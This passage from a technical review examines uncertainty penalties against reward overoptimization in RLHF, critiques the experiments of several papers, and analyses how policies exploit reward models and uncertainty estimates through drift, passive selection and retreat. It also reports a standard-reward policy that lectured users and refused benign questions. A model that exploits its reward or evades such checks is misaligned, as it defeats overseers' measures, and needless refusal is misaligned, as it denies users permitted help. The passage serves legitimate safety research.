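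| AdvPO | Plain PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO | Plain PPO with reference responses | +10.5 | +16 |
| AdvPO | Width penalty | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO | Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | +12.5 | +57 |
| AdvPO | Penalty from five LoRA adapters | +46.5 | +68 |

(The published table prints 10.0 where the win and loss rates differ by 10.5.)

If w and l are the win and loss rates on n prompts, the difference has a standard error of

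√((w + l − (w − l)²)/n).

This is 5 or 6 points for dialogue and 7 to 10 for summarization. The width penalty's lead over plain PPO on dialogue could therefore easily be due to chance, but its 20-point lead on summarization is a little over two standard errors.

The comparisons with ensembles are harder to interpret. The three smaller reward models roughly match the single one in total size, but they are probably worse at scoring responses, which would weaken the policy regardless of what their disagreement contributed. The adapter ensemble did even worse. On dialogue, AdvPO beat it by 46.5 points but beat plain PPO by only 11, which suggests that the adapter penalty was worse than no penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the adapter ensemble, one following the UP-RLHF method of Zhai and colleagues, and reported the better one for each dataset. Zhai and colleagues found a clear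 benefit, so the adapters in this comparison may have had unsuitable settings.

Plain PPO was also weaker than it could have been. Zhang and colleagues fixed its KL coefficient at 0.05 but chose AdvPO's b from four values. For PPO they kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts. Under overoptimization the proxy reward keeps rising, so this rule tends to pick a late checkpoint. For AdvPO they chose a checkpoint where the proxy reward was high and uncertainty was not still rising, which adds a form of early stopping. Applying the same stopping rule to plain PPO would take almost no extra computation and would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty itself.

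### How much the reference responses contribute

AdvPO differs from plain PPO in searching for the worst plausible reward function and in measuring the policy against reference responses. On summarization, giving PPO references too cuts AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, which is less than two standard errors from zero. On dialogue, where the references vary in quality, giving them to PPO barely changes the lead. References may help PPO by removing much of the offset between prompts, which would make the training signal less noisy.

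The worst-case search seems to have done little by itself on summarization. AdvPO with references beat both plain PPO and AdvPO without references by 57 points, but it beat the width penalty, which also had no references, by only 37. This suggests that subtracting a separate penalty from each response worked better than the less pessimistic search when neither used references. Win rates need not be transitive, however, so a direct comparison could turn out differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test a width penalty with references, so AdvPO's 37-point lead could come from the search, the references, or both.

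### Higher peaks or later declines

Plotting gold reward over a whole training run can show whether an uncertainty penalty improves the policy or only slows training. A penalty that only slows training delays the peak in gold reward without raising it. If the developer plots gold reward against KL divergence instead, the slower run should follow the same curve as the run without the penalty but end at a lower KL divergence.

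Zhang and colleagues produced such curves in their gold-model experiments. Plain PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the KL divergence small and the gold reward high. However, the plain PPO runs had no KL penalty, and an ordinary KL penalty would also have restrained the policy.

Zhai and colleagues used a KL penalty in both their method and the baseline. For summarization, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy against an ensemble of five adapters on a 350-million-parameter reward model, with preference labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model. Maximizing the adapters' average score led to clear overoptimization across four random seeds. Subtracting the adapters' disagreement from that average kept uncertainty under control and prevented gold reward from declining, although the proxy reward ended lower. Because both runs used the same kind of ensemble, this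 comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than most comparisons do.

The paper's full method reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence, which slower training alone would not explain. But the ordinary RLHF run used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so averaging five adapters may account for some of the improvement. The paper reports these results as curves, without win rates, and does not give the KL coefficient.

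Zhai and colleagues also use a different form of KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward, whereas they add β·(log(π/π_ref))² to the loss and minimize it directly. For a sampled response, the gradient of the square is 2·log(π/π_ref)·∇log π, which averages to twice the gradient of the KL divergence. With equal coefficients, the KL penalty would be twice as strong for their policy as for the baseline.

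They repeated the comparison with Llama2-7B as both the policy and the reward model, with the reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and again report a large gain over ordinary RLHF. The evaluator was SteamSHP-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model that is smaller than the reward model. Its training data include HH-RLHF, the source of the reward model's data, so the two could easily share errors.

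Sun and colleagues give the clearest evidence that an uncertainty penalty can raise the peak reward. They split four public preference datasets in half, trained an 8-billion-parameter PURM on one half, and trained a validation reward model on the other half to stand in for the true reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B as the policy on prompts from HH-RLHF. Under a standard reward model, the validation reward collapsed after about 1,500 steps. Using five standard reward models together delayed the collapse slightly. PURM with its penalty delayed it to about 3,000 steps and reached the highest validation reward of any method, so even the best policy checkpoint from the standard reward model would have scored lower.

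Most of PURM's benefit came from the penalty. With the penalty coefficient k set to 0, PURM did only slightly better than the standard model. It did best with k = 10, and with k = 100 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The average uncertainty stayed roughly between 0.04 and 0.14 during training, so k = 10 subtracted 0.4 to 1.4 points on average, while k = 100 would have subtracted 4 to 14. The validation reward only reached about 8, so the larger penalty could outweigh it.

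This result is limited because the validation model was trained on the same datasets as the proxy, so the two could share errors such as a preference for longer answers. Sun and colleagues also don't report a KL coefficient or any test of different penalty coefficients for the ensemble.

Answers from the final checkpoints illustrate the difference. When asked how much alcohol is safe to drink per day, the policy trained on the standard reward model lectured the user on why the question was inappropriate. It did the same when asked about getting free clothes. The PURM policy answered both questions. The standard run had collapsed long before its final checkpoint, so this comparison exaggerates the gap between the best policies each method produced.

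### Thresholds and filters

A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which responses to train on. Lou and colleagues ran PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs a variance, and penalized only responses whose variance exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 compared the trained policy with the policy it started from on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, judging each pair of responses in both orders. Without a threshold, the trained policy won 60.2% of comparisons. Thresholds of 10, 30 and 50 all gave higher win rates, with the highest at 50.

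Lou and colleagues suggest that the lower thresholds did worse because too few responses had acceptable uncertainty. But this pattern could appear even if the variance carried no information. They treat a threshold of zero as no training and an infinite one as plain PPO, so the threshold also controls how much the policy learns. If plain PPO had trained past its best point, an intermediate amount of training would do best whichever responses were penalized. Penalizing an equally large random set of responses would test this, as would evaluating earlier checkpoints of the plain PPO run. The KL coefficient was probably not tuned, since the experiments used a public training library's default settings unless stated otherwise.

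Their experiment with iterative DPO is more convincing. In each round, the policy wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs made the policy degenerate. Training on the half with the lowest uncertainty did better than using the library's recommended reward model, which closely suits the starting policy. Training on a random half would probably have reduced the damage without producing such a gain, so the rankings with high variance seem to have been unreliable.

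### Variation between training runs

A single pair of training runs cannot show how often a penalty helps. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, or 1,120 policies in all. Their method does not subtract uncertainty from the reward. It multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance σ² of its reward, and maximizes

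E[r̂ − β·σ²·log(π/π_ref)].

The policy can then move further from the reference where the reward is more certain. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact solution

π = π_ref·exp((r̂ − ν)/(βσ²) − 1),

where ν makes the probabilities add up to one. (The paper's version omits ν, which is correct only if all the variances are equal.) As σ² grows, the exponent approaches −1 whatever the proxy reward. A highly uncertain exploit would therefore end up at about 37% of its reference probability, however well it scores.

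In one combination, GPT-2 learned from the average score of ten 2-billion-parameter reward models, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. In the other six, a language model gave each text a range of plausible ratings for aesthetic value on a scale from 1 to 100. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The table shows how many policies ended up with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

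| Policy | Source of the reward | Below reference, plain PPO | Below reference, variance-weighted PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

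Average true rewards were about the same under both methods, but true rewards varied less between policies under the variance-weighted method, with variances 2.5 to 9 times smaller. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in risk are statistically significant, but with 80 policies per method, only the four largest are. Among the other three, the reduction from 48% to 41% has a one-sided p-value of about 0.19, not the reported 0.028, and the reduction from 29% to 24% has a p-value of about 0.24.

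The six experiments with language-model ratings provide little evidence about overoptimization. The training reward averages out to the true reward, so a policy that maximizes it also maximizes the true reward and has no systematic error to exploit. The policies also hardly improved. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the reported averages, variances and risks imply that they gained at most about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale.

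The baseline also had a much weaker KL penalty, at least in the algorithm as printed, where plain PPO has a KL coefficient of 1. A response with a 20-point range of ratings has a variance of 20²/12, or about 33, so the variance-weighted method would apply a KL penalty 33 times as strong to that response. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the rating scale to 1–10, which makes the two penalties more alike, the ratio of the variances fell from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute the drop to smaller differences in uncertainty between responses, which would also reduce the benefit. A plain PPO run with a KL coefficient equal to the average σ² would distinguish between the two explanations.

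The GPT-2 experiment is the strongest of the seven because the reward models could make systematic errors and the average gain was no smaller under the variance-weighted method, whereas a stronger KL penalty would normally have reduced it. But the experiment used ten full reward models, so it supports using uncertainty in general more than it supports any lightweight estimate.

### Measured costs

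Few of these studies measured how much training time their penalties add. Zhang and colleagues report that, in their gold-model experiments, training a reward model took about one day and a PPO run took two, on eight A100 GPUs. Training two more reward models of the same size for an ensemble would raise the total from three days to five. They did not compare how long policy training takes with an ensemble and with the width. Ono and colleagues provide the closest measurement, a 50% increase in step time with their own version of AdvPO, but the increase may depend on the implementation.

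For Llama2-7B, the five adapters of Zhai and colleagues contain 1.25% as many weights as the base model and take up less than 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The term that keeps the adapters different from each other adds training time.

PURM needs only one extra output, and Sun and colleagues count fewer than ten changed lines of code in each of three places. Their printed code does more computation than the method requires. It runs the reward model twice, once for the mean and once for the standard deviation, although a single pass produces both. It also calculates the overlap between every pair of stored responses when it needs only the newest response's overlaps.

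### Scale of the evidence

Miao and colleagues tested their distance penalty on policies with up to 8 billion parameters. The largest policies whose size the other papers state have 7 billion. The distance penalty is the only lightweight penalty here that beat a KL penalty on the same reward model across several policy models. Training runs lasted a few thousand steps at most. Zhang and colleagues propose testing models of about 70 billion parameters as a next step.

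Larger models could change the results in either direction. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, which leaves less for a penalty to correct. But a more capable policy may find exploits that a smaller one would not, and longer training gives it more time to find them.

Work from 2026 has extended the methods more than the scale. Pan and colleagues leave policy training with UARM to future work, and Lee and colleagues tested it on mathematics and other reasoning problems, not open-ended chat.

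Several of the researchers work at companies that develop language models. Zhang's team includes ByteDance employees, Lou's includes Baichuan employees, and Sun's includes Xiaohongshu employees. Their papers describe research experiments, and none reports using an uncertainty penalty to train a released product.

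## When optimization exploits the uncertainty estimate itself

The penalized score r̂ − k·u is a second proxy for the true reward, with errors of its own. The argument that optimization will exploit those errors has four premises:

1. For some bad responses, r̂ is too high and u is too low to make up for it.
2. Lowering k·u by a point benefits the policy as much as raising r̂ by a point, whether or not the response has become more reliable.
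3. The policy can produce these responses.
4. Their penalized scores are higher than those of the good responses the policy could produce instead.

If all four premises hold, hard enough optimization ends at responses with overestimated reward and underestimated uncertainty. The premise that lowering k·u helps as much as raising the estimated reward by the same amount follows from the formula. The other three depend on the uncertainty estimate, the policy and the amount of optimization.

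### What it would take to rule out misses

Suppose k·u(y) were at least as large as the error |r̂(y) − r*(y)| for every response y to a prompt. Let ŷ be the response with the highest penalized score. Then for any other response y,

r*(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − k·u(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y) − k·u(y) ≥ r*(y) − 2k·u(y).

The selected response could be at most 2k·u(y) worse than y, so an exploit could never displace a much better response with low uncertainty.

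*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee of this kind for offline model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its environment from a fixed set of recordings and then practises inside the model. The method subtracts an estimate of the model's error from the reward. The theorem requires this estimate to bound the error for every state and action, and the paper acknowledges that its practical estimator isn't guaranteed to do so.

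A bound that holds for 99.9% of responses is not enough, because the inequality fails if the bound fails only for ŷ, the response that optimization selected.

### When the remaining errors are harmless

A few underestimates of the uncertainty u do not necessarily lower the true reward. Because of the optimizer's curse, the selected response's penalized score may overstate its quality, but the amount depends on how common large errors are.

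Afrin and Shihab give a limit for best-of-K selection, where K is the number of candidates. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an error, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The selected response's score then overstates its quality by at most

√(2v·log K)

on average, apart from any offset common to all the candidates. They prove this for the average score of several evaluators, but the proof works for any score of this form, including a penalized one.

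If u has a correlation of ρ with the error in r̂, the best k multiplies v by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.36, selecting from 200 candidates with the penalty has about the same limit as selecting from 100 without it. With ρ = 0.9, selecting from about 30 billion candidates has that same limit. A good estimate would therefore almost solve the problem if the remaining errors were roughly normal, but missed exploits are rare errors far larger than a normal distribution would predict.

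### Whether the two errors coincide

If the reward model overrates one response in 1,000, and the uncertainty estimate u is independently too low for one in 20, only one response in 20,000 has both errors. But a lightweight estimate usually computes u from the same embedding as the predicted reward r̂, so the errors may not be independent. Feature collapse causes both errors at once, so the estimate misses every exploit of this type.

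Exploits that rely on a poorly determined weight in the last layer can still get a large u. A miss rate measured on one type of exploit is therefore weak evidence about the miss rate on the other.

Computing u from a separate network would make the errors more independent, but can also make the estimate less useful. Yu and colleagues' novelty penalty worked much better with the reward model's own features than with those of a random network.

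### One missed exploit in 20,000

Suppose one response in 1,000 from the reference policy is an exploit, and the estimate misses 5% of exploits. Then one response in 20,000 is a missed exploit. The table shows the chance that n samples include at least one missed exploit.

| n | Any exploit | Missed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 512 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 12,500 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

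The expected number of missed exploits is 0.005 among 100 samples and five among 100,000. A test at n = 512 would make the penalty appear to prevent exploitation, although it only delays it until n is larger.

If the estimate detects a share d of exploits, it takes 1/(1 − d) times as many samples to reach the same expected number of misses. The customary measure of best-of-n optimization is close to log n − 1 for large n, so the estimate delays the failure by

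ln(1/(1 − d)) nats.

This is 3.0 nats at a detection rate of 95%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Each tenfold reduction in misses adds 2.3 nats.

The same quantity appears in the exact solution for reinforcement learning, where each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). Suppose exploits score four points higher than all other responses, and β = 0.5. Without a penalty, exploits make up 75% of the policy's output. If the penalty eliminates the exploits it detects, the ones it misses make up 13%. Halving β to 0.25 raises the missed exploits' share to 99.8%.

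These calculations assume that a missed exploit outscores every good response, which becomes less certain as n grows. If good responses have normally distributed scores, the best of 100,000 is about 4.4 standard deviations above average, so it would outscore a missed exploit that is only 4 above. The calculations also assume a fixed detection rate, which is reasonable for best-of-n but less so for a policy that changes during training.

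### Passive selection

In best-of-n, a larger sample contains more cases that the estimate misses, and selection picks one of them, even though the policy does nothing to evade the estimate. In the best-of-n results of Yu and colleagues, accuracy fell at large n even with their novelty penalty. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Dataset | Proxy reward with novelty penalty | Lowest novelty alone |
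|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Most of the large fall on BigBench-Hard with the combined score probably came from the proxy reward, which still had enough influence to select answers whose scores the penalty had lowered too little. The last column suggests that exploitation of the uncertainty estimate was not the main cause. Selecting on novelty alone puts all the optimization pressure on u, so wrongly low values of u should do at least as much damage there, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

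The other declines are small, and a peak chosen from several values of n is partly luck. (The paper also reports a 15.5% boost on GSM8K, but this compares the penalized score's peak with the unpenalized score's final accuracy. Comparing final accuracies gives 13%.)

### Gradual drift

Training can steer a policy toward changes that the uncertainty estimate u doesn't detect. If a small change in style raises the penalized score, r̂ − ku, training makes it more common, and later updates can push it further. Suppose a policy can change its answers in two ways, each of which raises r̂ by one point per unit of change. The first also raises u by one point per unit. The second leaves u unchanged because the embedding barely represents it. With k = 2, the first change lowers the penalized score by one point per unit and the second raises it by one point, so training suppresses the first and reinforces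 the second.

Average uncertainty stays flat throughout, so steady uncertainty during penalized training is weak evidence of safety. Zhai et al. and Sun et al. both report that uncertainty stayed under control with their penalties. That would happen whether the policy avoided unreliable responses or found ones that the estimate missed. The papers' separate measurements of reward are better evidence that the penalties worked.

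Few experiments with reward models test for drift directly. Most of the evidence that u rises on exploits comes from policies trained on the proxy reward alone, with no penalty on u. A direct test would be to train one policy with the penalty and one without, collect responses with similar proxy rewards from both, and compare how well u tracks the reward model's error in each set. If u tracked the error less well for the policy trained with the penalty, that would indicate that the policy had learned to exploit u.

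*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides a partial test. It measured the rank correlation between ensemble spread and the true error of learned models of simulated robots. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.82 on recordings from other policies but 0.61 on behaviour from policies that had exploited the model. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both cases. The exploiting policies had trained without a penalty on the spread, so the drop to 0.61 does not include any loss from optimizing against it.

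*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how far an agent can drift when training doesn't correct an error. The agent moved around a two-dimensional plane and practised in runs of 10 steps instead of the full 30. It could reach some places only on the last step, so training used its estimates of their value but never corrected them. Performance improved for 25 rounds of training. The agent then began to aim for places with overestimated values, and after about 160 rounds it reached the places whose estimates were never corrected, and performance collapsed.

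Supplying the correct values for those states prevented the collapse, although they made up only 0.4% of the states involved in training. The errors were in value estimates rather than uncertainty estimates, but a policy could drift in the same way towards a small region where the uncertainty estimate u is wrongly low.

### Retreat to familiar responses

A policy can also raise its penalized score by accepting a lower predicted reward for lower uncertainty. Suppose a detailed answer has r̂ = 4 and u = 1, while a vague stock reply has r̂ = 1 and u = 0.1. The stock reply has the higher penalized score once k exceeds about 3.3, even if the detailed answer is better.

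*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. All the recorded data come from one machine, which pays out half the time. An ensemble trained on those data was about ten times as uncertain about the other machine. A large enough penalty therefore always favors the familiar machine, however well the other one pays. If the estimated payouts were 0.5 for the familiar machine and 0.6 for the other, with uncertainties of 0.03 and 0.3, any penalty weight k above 0.37 would favor the familiar machine.

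The uncertainty estimate in this example is already accurate, so improving it would not help. Using a smaller k or collecting data on the unfamiliar option would fix the problem. An agent without the penalty can try the unfamiliar machine and switch back if it pays badly. A language model usually cannot do this within one answer, so a wrong guess has worse consequences and some caution is easier to justify.

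Retreat should be easier to notice than drift, since the proxy reward stalls or falls while u stays low. But a developer who sees only low uncertainty could mistake retreat for success. There is little direct evidence of this failure with reward models. When Sun and colleagues set k to 100, PURM's policy failed to learn a stable strategy. This shows that a penalty can be too strong, but not that the policy became bland.

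### How penalties fared in learned simulations

Researchers have studied uncertainty penalties for longer in offline model-based reinforcement learning than in reward modelling. *MOPO* tests its algorithm with and without an uncertainty penalty on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated robots. The penalty raised the average score on 11 of them, in one case from 9.7 to 63.3 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On the other, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. The scores varied widely between training runs.

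*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined a MOPO-style penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots.

*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found that MOPO's uncertainty measure predicted the model's error poorly in two tasks that required behaviour unlike the recordings. COMBO trains the agent to assign lower values to situations from the learned model and higher values to recorded ones, without estimating uncertainty. In a third such task, where a robot arm trained on recordings of opening a door had to close it, COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for MOPO.

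Part of MOPO's weakness was poor tuning. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaced its uncertainty measure with the ensemble's standard deviation, lengthened the practice runs and adjusted the penalty coefficient automatically. With the same settings for all the D4RL tasks, this version scored 49.0 on average, 43% more than MOPO with settings chosen for each task. Tuning the settings for each task raised the average to 65.2, about the same as COMBO's 64.1.

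Sims and colleagues then tested what the penalties were correcting by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. The simulator has no errors, so every penalty based on the model's uncertainty became zero. The score on one hopping dataset fell from 112.6 to 6.1, and on one walking dataset from 115.2 to 7.7. If model error had been the main problem, performance should have improved.

The paper traces the collapse to uncorrected values at the end of short practice runs. The penalties had been suppressing these values by accident, because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the recordings. A penalty can therefore improve results for years for a reason other than the one its designers gave. The problem of uncorrected values does not arise with reward models that score complete responses, but a reward-model penalty could likewise help just by keeping a policy near familiar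 text.

Penalties may also be less necessary than they seemed. Ni and colleagues trained agents on the average outcome across an ensemble of plausible models, with no uncertainty penalty, and matched leading cautious methods across 33 datasets. Their method did best on low-quality data, where staying close to the recorded data is least useful. It still uses an uncertainty estimate to end each practice run before the model's errors accumulate.

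*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that, in the field's experience, uncertainty usually correlates well with prediction error in unfamiliar situations, but inaccurate estimates often harm performance.

### Refitting and combining estimates

A developer can update the uncertainty estimate by collecting responses from the current policy, having people label them, and retraining both the estimate and the reward model. This is efficient because optimization makes the exploits that the estimate misses more common in the policy's output. If they make up one response in 20,000, a developer needs about 60,000 random responses for a 95% chance of including one. Once they make up 5% of the output, about 60 responses are enough. Annotators still have to recognize the exploit, and the policy may then find a rarer one. If a round of retraining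 removes 90% of the remaining missed exploits, it delays the next failure by another 2.3 nats of best-of-n optimization.

The new responses need labels, because refitting a distance measure or a novelty network on unlabelled responses from the policy would make the policy's exploits count as familiar and lower their uncertainty estimate u. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning rely on this effect to make the novelty bonus fade as the agent revisits a state. In a penalty, the same effect removes the protection where the policy has started to exploit the reward model.

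Another defense is to combine estimates that make different errors. Two independent estimates that each miss 5% of exploits would both miss 0.25%, which doubles the delay from 3.0 to 6.0 nats. If a shared embedding causes both to miss the same 2%, the delay is only 3.9 nats. The combined estimate also has to stay high when only one of the two is high. One way to do this is to put them on the same scale and take the larger. Averaging them can dilute the high value.

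Afrin and Shihab show how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of adding evaluators. If J evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of c, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J/(1 + (J − 1)c)

independent ones. The earlier figure of 1.5 for four evaluators implies c ≈ 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. Under their limit on overstatement, the four evaluators allow selection from 1,000 candidates with the same limit that one evaluator has for 100. Four independent evaluators would allow 100 million.

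Using more evaluators still helped a little. In a test on school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of five evaluators led to a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single evaluator, with an interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

### KL limits and held-out checks

A KL limit restricts the policy even where u is wrong, because it does not depend on the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it complements ensembles, although it does not correct the reward model's errors. But a rare exploit takes up little of a KL budget. If responses of some kind have probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained one, the KL divergence is at least

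q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For p = 1/20,000, a limit of 1 nat allows missed exploits to make up as much as 14% of the output, and a limit of 3 nats allows 37%. At 9.9 nats, they could make up all of it. The policies that Zhai and colleagues trained moved 50 nats or more from their starting point, so a limit at that level would exclude very little. A limit tight enough to keep these exploits rare would also prevent much useful learning.

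In *Pessimism's Paradox*, the policies kept closer to their reference before reinforcement learning were also penalized more strongly for drifting during it. The policy restricted most tightly in both stages had the most damage. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason to test KL limits rather than assume that tighter ones are safer.

A developer can also keep one estimate out of training and use it to check the other. If the training estimate stays flat while the held-out one rises, the policy may be exploiting the training estimate. The check detects only errors that the two estimates do not share, so a second estimate from the same embedding cannot reveal feature collapse. The check also becomes less reliable with use, because selecting checkpoints by the held-out estimate optimizes against it. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints this way applies about 1.4 nats of optimization.

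Detecting an error that all the evaluators share requires evidence of quality beyond their scores, such as human judgments or problems with known answers.

Another learned evaluator is an unreliable check. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two held-out evaluators had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so developers could reach opposite conclusions depending on which evaluator they used.

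Even good outside evidence may be too scarce to provide a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures of quality, whose errors are unrelated, to derive a limit on the error of the selected response. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Their theory covers search that adapts to earlier scores only if the evaluators' errors remain well behaved given everything the search has already tried. Policy training can violate that condition because each update moves the policy towards responses that the evaluators have already overrated.
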